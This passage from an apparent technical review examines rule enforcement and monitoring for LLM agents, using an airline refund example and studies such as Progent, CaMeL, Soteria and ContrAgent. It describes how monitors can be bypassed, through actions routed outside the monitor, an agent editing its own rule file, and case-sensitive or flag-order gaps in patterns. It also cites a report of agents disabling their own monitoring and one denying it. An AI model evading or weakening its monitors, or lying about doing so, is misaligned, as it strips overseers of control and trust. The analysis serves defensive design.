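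On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. But the system automatically approved every expansion in that experiment, so monotonic confinement placed no limit on the agent. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o wrote good policies, and the first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues report that the number of completed harmless tasks stayed the same or fell slightly across the models they tested. Progent seems to have reduced useful work less than CaMeL did, but the two experiments used different models.

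VeriGuard has a model write the policy as program code. According to Xiao and colleagues, the system formally verifies this code before using it. The model therefore makes its judgment before the agent runs, and the same facts always produce the same verdict. But verification can't correct a bad specification, such as one that sets "a reasonable price" at 150 euros for a customer who would never pay more than 100.

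### Confirmation as a precondition

Asking a person can turn an unclear condition into one that code can check. The airline can show a button labelled "Cancel B17 for 40 euros" instead of interpreting a reply like "Fine, I suppose I have no choice". The precondition of `cancel` then requires a record that the customer pressed the button. The record should contain the booking and the fee, so that the agent can't use a confirmation for B17 to cancel B18, or to charge 60 euros instead of 40. Code can check this record, but it can't check whether the customer read the button.

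The right person to ask depends on the question. Only Ana can say which flight she would accept. But a supervisor, not Ana, has to decide whether to make an exception to the refund policy or expand the agent's permissions, because Ana may benefit.

In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The share of tasks that people would have to review could be higher, since one task can have several updates. In Progent's manual mode, a person also reviews the first policy for every task.

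No attacks succeeded when a reviewer manually checked the first policy and every expansion and removed inappropriate rules. A busy supervisor or an impatient customer may be less careful. Shi and colleagues list user mistakes as a limitation, and in their main experiment they had the system approve every expansion to simulate a user with little awareness of security. Automatic approval sets a useful lower limit, but neither experiment measures how carefully people review requests in ordinary use.

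False alarms are likely to make careful review harder. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations would lead to a wrongful refund, and the airline sends every flagged conversation to a supervisor. If the 20 checks from the earlier calculation catch all 10, they also flag about 329 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 3% of the flagged conversations are real problems, so a supervisor who approved every case without reading it would be right 97% of the time.

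### The designs compared

| Design | Deterministic part | Assumption | Typical failure | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges the condition (ShieldAgent) | Combining the judgments | The judgments and rule weights are good | A misread message produces a wrong verdict | Flags 4.8% of safe runs on average; takes 31 to 34 seconds per run |
| A learned model predicts a breach (ProbGuard) | Calculating the risk from the chain | Future runs resemble recorded ones, and the state includes everything relevant | Too many warnings, or a warning that comes too late | Completion falls from 59.4% to 47.7% with reconsideration, or to 10.4% with the strictest halting |
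| Data origin (CaMeL) | Tracking labels and applying policies | Trusted sources contain the right values | Blocks a legitimate value or accepts an outdated one | Completes 49 of 97 harmless tasks, with no undefended baseline |
| Tool permissions (Progent) | Checking calls and detecting expansions | The first policy fits the task | Permits a harmful call that fits the policy | Little or no loss of completed tasks |
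| A person confirms | Requiring a matching confirmation | The person understands the request and reads it | Approval out of habit | 6% of Progent's policy updates need approval, plus the first policy in manual mode |

The airline can combine these designs so that a model's mistake never removes a protection. Code would always require a supervisor's approval for B17 and an account number from the booking database. A model could read the conversation for signs of trouble, such as a customer who seems not to have understood the fee, but it could only add a question for the customer or supervisor. A false alarm would mean that someone has to answer an unnecessary question, and if the model missed a real problem, the refund would still have to pass the code's checks.

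## How much does a report of full compliance establish?

Suppose the airline runs its agent behind a monitor for a month and the log shows no violations. It can't yet conclude that the agent followed the refund policy. The guarantee that a monitor gives is conditional. If

1. the formal rules match the policy,
2. the monitor's facts about each booking are true (grounding),
3. the tools do what their descriptions say,
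4. every action passes through the monitor, and
5. the agent can't alter the monitor or its records,

then the agent never breaks the policy. Even this conclusion covers only safety properties, because a monitor can't make an agent meet an obligation.

### Five wrongful refunds with a clean log

Any of the five premises can fail without leaving a violation in the log.

| Premise | How it fails | Why the log shows no violation |
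|---|---|---|
| The rules match the policy | The precondition of `refund` is "cancelled or approved" | B17 is cancelled, so the formal rule holds |
| Grounding is correct | A program marks B17 as approved because the customer wrote that it was | The monitor reads `approved` as true |
| Tools behave as described | `refund(B17)` pays the customer but returns an error, so the agent calls it again | The monitor has recorded the first call as failed |
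| Every action passes through the monitor | The agent sends the payment from a terminal | The monitor never receives the call |
| The agent can't alter the monitor | While fixing an unrelated error, the agent changes the file that contains the refund rules | The monitor now enforces weaker rules |

When an agent can write its own commands, the monitor may receive a call without detecting what it does. One rule that He and colleagues wrote for Soteria forbids database queries containing `DROP TABLE`, the command for deleting a table. The published formula looks for the words in capitals, but databases generally accept `drop table` too. Another rule searches for destructive file commands such as `rm -rf` but would miss `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing.

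The last premise can fail in practice. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. ContrAgent assumes that the surrounding software reports events faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues write that protecting that reporting channel is outside the scope of their work. The airline can secure the fourth and fifth premises with ordinary access control. The payment system should accept calls only from the monitor, and the agent's account should have no permission to change the rules or the log.

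The airline can also estimate how much the premises matter. If premise i fails in a share qᵢ of sessions, then

share of sessions that follow the policy ≥ 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅)

If the monitor's facts are wrong in 1% of sessions and each of the other premises fails in 0.1%, the airline can rely on the compliance report in at least 98.6% of sessions. More accurate booking records will raise this figure much more than a better proof about the monitor's code. The failure rates can also change, because a customer who discovers that the rules allow unapproved refunds may tell others.

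### A fact that changes after the check

The grounding of a fact can be correct when the monitor checks it but wrong by the time the tool acts. For example, Soteria requires `no_flown` to come before `cancel` but does not limit the time between them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | `no_flown(B17)` returns true |
| 9:05 | The agent asks the customer to confirm the cancellation |
| 9:40 | The flight leaves with the customer on board |
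| 12:10 | The customer lands and replies "yes", and the agent calls `cancel(B17)` |

The monitor allows the cancellation because the trace contains the required check, so the customer may get a refund for a flight already taken. Tests in a simulated airline don't reveal this problem, because no plane takes off while the agent waits for a reply.

Requiring a check within the last minute would shorten the gap to at most a minute. Closing it requires making the check and the action a single operation that nothing can interrupt. The payment system could lock the record, pay B17 only if the database still shows an approval and no earlier refund, and keep the lock until the payment is complete. If a supervisor withdraws the approval first, the payment fails. If the payment starts first, the withdrawal comes too late, but the agent has still followed the policy. This works for facts in the airline's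 own database, but not for a dispute the customer has opened with a bank, because the airline can't lock the bank's records.

### Scoring a monitor by its own rules

Suppose ten of 100 refund requests are for cancelled bookings that nobody has approved. A monitor with the faulty rule "cancelled or approved" lets all 100 refunds through. Conformance is 100% when scored against that faulty rule, but 90% when scored against the rule the airline intended.

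Studies of monitors usually report the first kind of score. He and colleagues count a run as conformant if it breaks none of the formulas that Soteria enforces, and Agent-C's 100% has the same basis. These results are evidence that the monitors work, but they don't show whether the formulas express the policy.

Soteria has 98 formulas: 24 for the airline tasks, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted them, and the researchers then checked each policy clause by clause to confirm that the formulas covered every rule about changing data that a monitor could enforce from the trace. This took a few hours per benchmark. Later, while auditing the results, they corrected some rules they had encoded wrongly and added others that were missing.

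These changes probably brought the formulas closer to the policies, but they also show that the first review missed errors. He and colleagues don't report how many rules they changed. They found the errors using results from the same benchmark tasks, so there is no separate set of tasks for estimating how many errors remain.

The published formulas still have gaps:

| Policy | What the formulas leave out |
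|---|---|
| An insured customer may cancel for health or weather reasons | They require insurance but don't check the reason |
| Compensation is 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one | They accept either rate for either event |
| The agent must identify a shop's customer before changing an order | They don't require the order to belong to the customer it identified |

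One of the paper's own example plans tests the reason for cancelling, the condition in the first row, but the formula doesn't. The second gap matters when, for example, two passengers on a delayed flight qualify for compensation and the right amount is 100 dollars. The monitor would block 150 dollars but allow 200, the amount for a cancelled flight. It would also let the agent send the correct 100 dollars twice, because no formula limits the number of payments.

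The benchmark would normally catch a wrong payment in the final database. Safe success is therefore better evidence than conformance, because half of it is checked against an answer key that doesn't depend on the formulas. With Gemini 3 Flash, Soteria had 100% conformance on the 114 retail tasks but failed 62 of them. Some of those failures may have been harmless, such as passing a customer to a human unnecessarily. An airline serving real customers has no answer key, so it would see only the conformance rate.

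Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent's rules on 5,435 recorded runs that SOPBench counts as unsafe. The rules caught 75.1% of them, so about 1,350 unsafe runs would have counted as fully compliant. To test whether grounding caused the misses, the researchers supplied the true value of the most influential fact, which was whether the forbidden action had succeeded. Detection rose only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining failures to missing rules.

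The detection rate varied between models and was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. This is hard to reconcile with the live experiment, where an agent using the same model left 98% of forbidden tasks undone with ContrAgent in place. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### How one rule produced a score of zero

A conformance score also depends on which rules it includes. Xiao and colleagues rescored 4,464 recorded runs of τ²-bench, in which four models had attempted each task four times. They counted a task as reliably completed only if all four attempts reached the correct final state and broke none of their 37 rules. By this measure, Claude 3.7 reliably completed no tasks in any of the three domains.

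Most of this was due to the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which Claude broke in nearly all its successful runs. Even if 3% of its runs had followed this rule, the chance of four in a row would be less than one in a million (0.03⁴), assuming independent runs. The table gives Claude's results with and without the rule, as percentages of tasks:

| Domain | Correct in all four attempts | Correct, with no rule broken | Same, ignoring the text-and-tool rule |
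|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6 | 0 | 59 |
| Airline | 36.0 | 0 | 26 |
| Telecom | 25.4 | 0 | 19 |

In retail, this one rule moves Claude from first place to last. The next best model, GPT-4.1, was correct in all four attempts on 52.6% of the tasks, so no set of rules could raise its score above that. In the airline domain, Claude also lost ten points to other violations. Its 26% there is below the scores of GPT-4.1 (28%) and o4-mini (30%), even with the rule included for those two.

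The rule may have a good purpose, since an agent that writes "your refund is on its way" while calling `refund` promises the money before knowing whether the payment will succeed. But this is much less serious than an unapproved refund, and a single conformance score gives both the same weight. The airline would learn more from a separate count of violations for each rule, along with the amount of money involved.

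### Grading the published evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents. They graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Each claim started at "High" and dropped one level for each of these problems found in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, tests in narrow settings, and too little data.

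Seven of the nine claims received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The other two were rated "Moderate", but neither is about whether enforcement works. One is that no agent has scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models write syntactically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

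One of the seven claims is that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, with evidence from Agent-C and AgentSpec. GRADE fits this claim poorly because it was made for measured effects, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. If a monitor blocks every call that would break a formula, repeating the experiment should give 100% again. The uncertainty is about how often the five premises hold outside the benchmark, which none of the experiments measured.

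Dantas and colleagues also conclude that no approach combines soundness, completeness, scalability, semantic grounding and preserved usefulness. Runtime monitors can follow agents that plan as they go, but they guarantee only the next step or a short sequence. Pre-deployment checks can cover a whole workflow, but only if developers set it in advance. Soteria, which isn't among the 38 studies, checks whole plans that a model writes during the task. It still relies on people to confirm that its formulas and tool descriptions are correct, so it doesn't provide the missing semantic grounding.

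The review also has weaknesses, which it describes in detail. One person selected the studies. Three co-authors later screened 37 records independently and mostly agreed, but they found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, including ShieldAgent, and unanimously rejected three that it had included. The main search ended in May 2026, and ContrAgent is missing too. The grades may also be generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues suggest that readers who prefer this stricter starting point lower each grade by one level, which would leave no claim above "Low".

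### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI safety in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
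- A verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

Soteria has a small version of each. Its tool contracts describe what the agent's calls do, its formulas define what is acceptable, and the program verifier Dafny checks the plan. The guarantee is conditional, like the airline's, because it holds only "relative to the world model".

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this condition is too hard to meet for the most serious threats. Formal proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major dangers from AI.

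A world model doesn't have to be exact if it includes every outcome that could occur. Suppose the airline's model allows for three outcomes whenever the agent calls `refund`: the payment succeeds, it fails, or it succeeds but returns an error. If a plan is safe in all three cases, nobody has to predict which one will occur. But the verifier can prove fewer plans safe as more outcomes are added, and the model offers no protection against an outcome that nobody included.

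Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give another answer in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They keep several hypotheses about the world, weight each by how well it fits the data, and derive bounds on the probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis is true. A guardrail can rely on a hypothesis that is pessimistic but still plausible. For example, if the most likely hypothesis gives a 1% chance that a refund will go to the wrong person and another plausible one gives 10%, the guardrail would use 10%. But the bounds hold only if the true hypothesis is among those considered, so this approach also depends on an assumption about the model.

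Dickson's objection is weaker for much of the airline's problem because the agent acts on software. A developer can specify exactly what it means for a database to record B17 as approved and not yet refunded, and a proof about those records doesn't require a theory of physics. The objection still applies where the records describe people, because the database can't establish that the person asking for the refund is Ana or that the supervisor approved the right claim.
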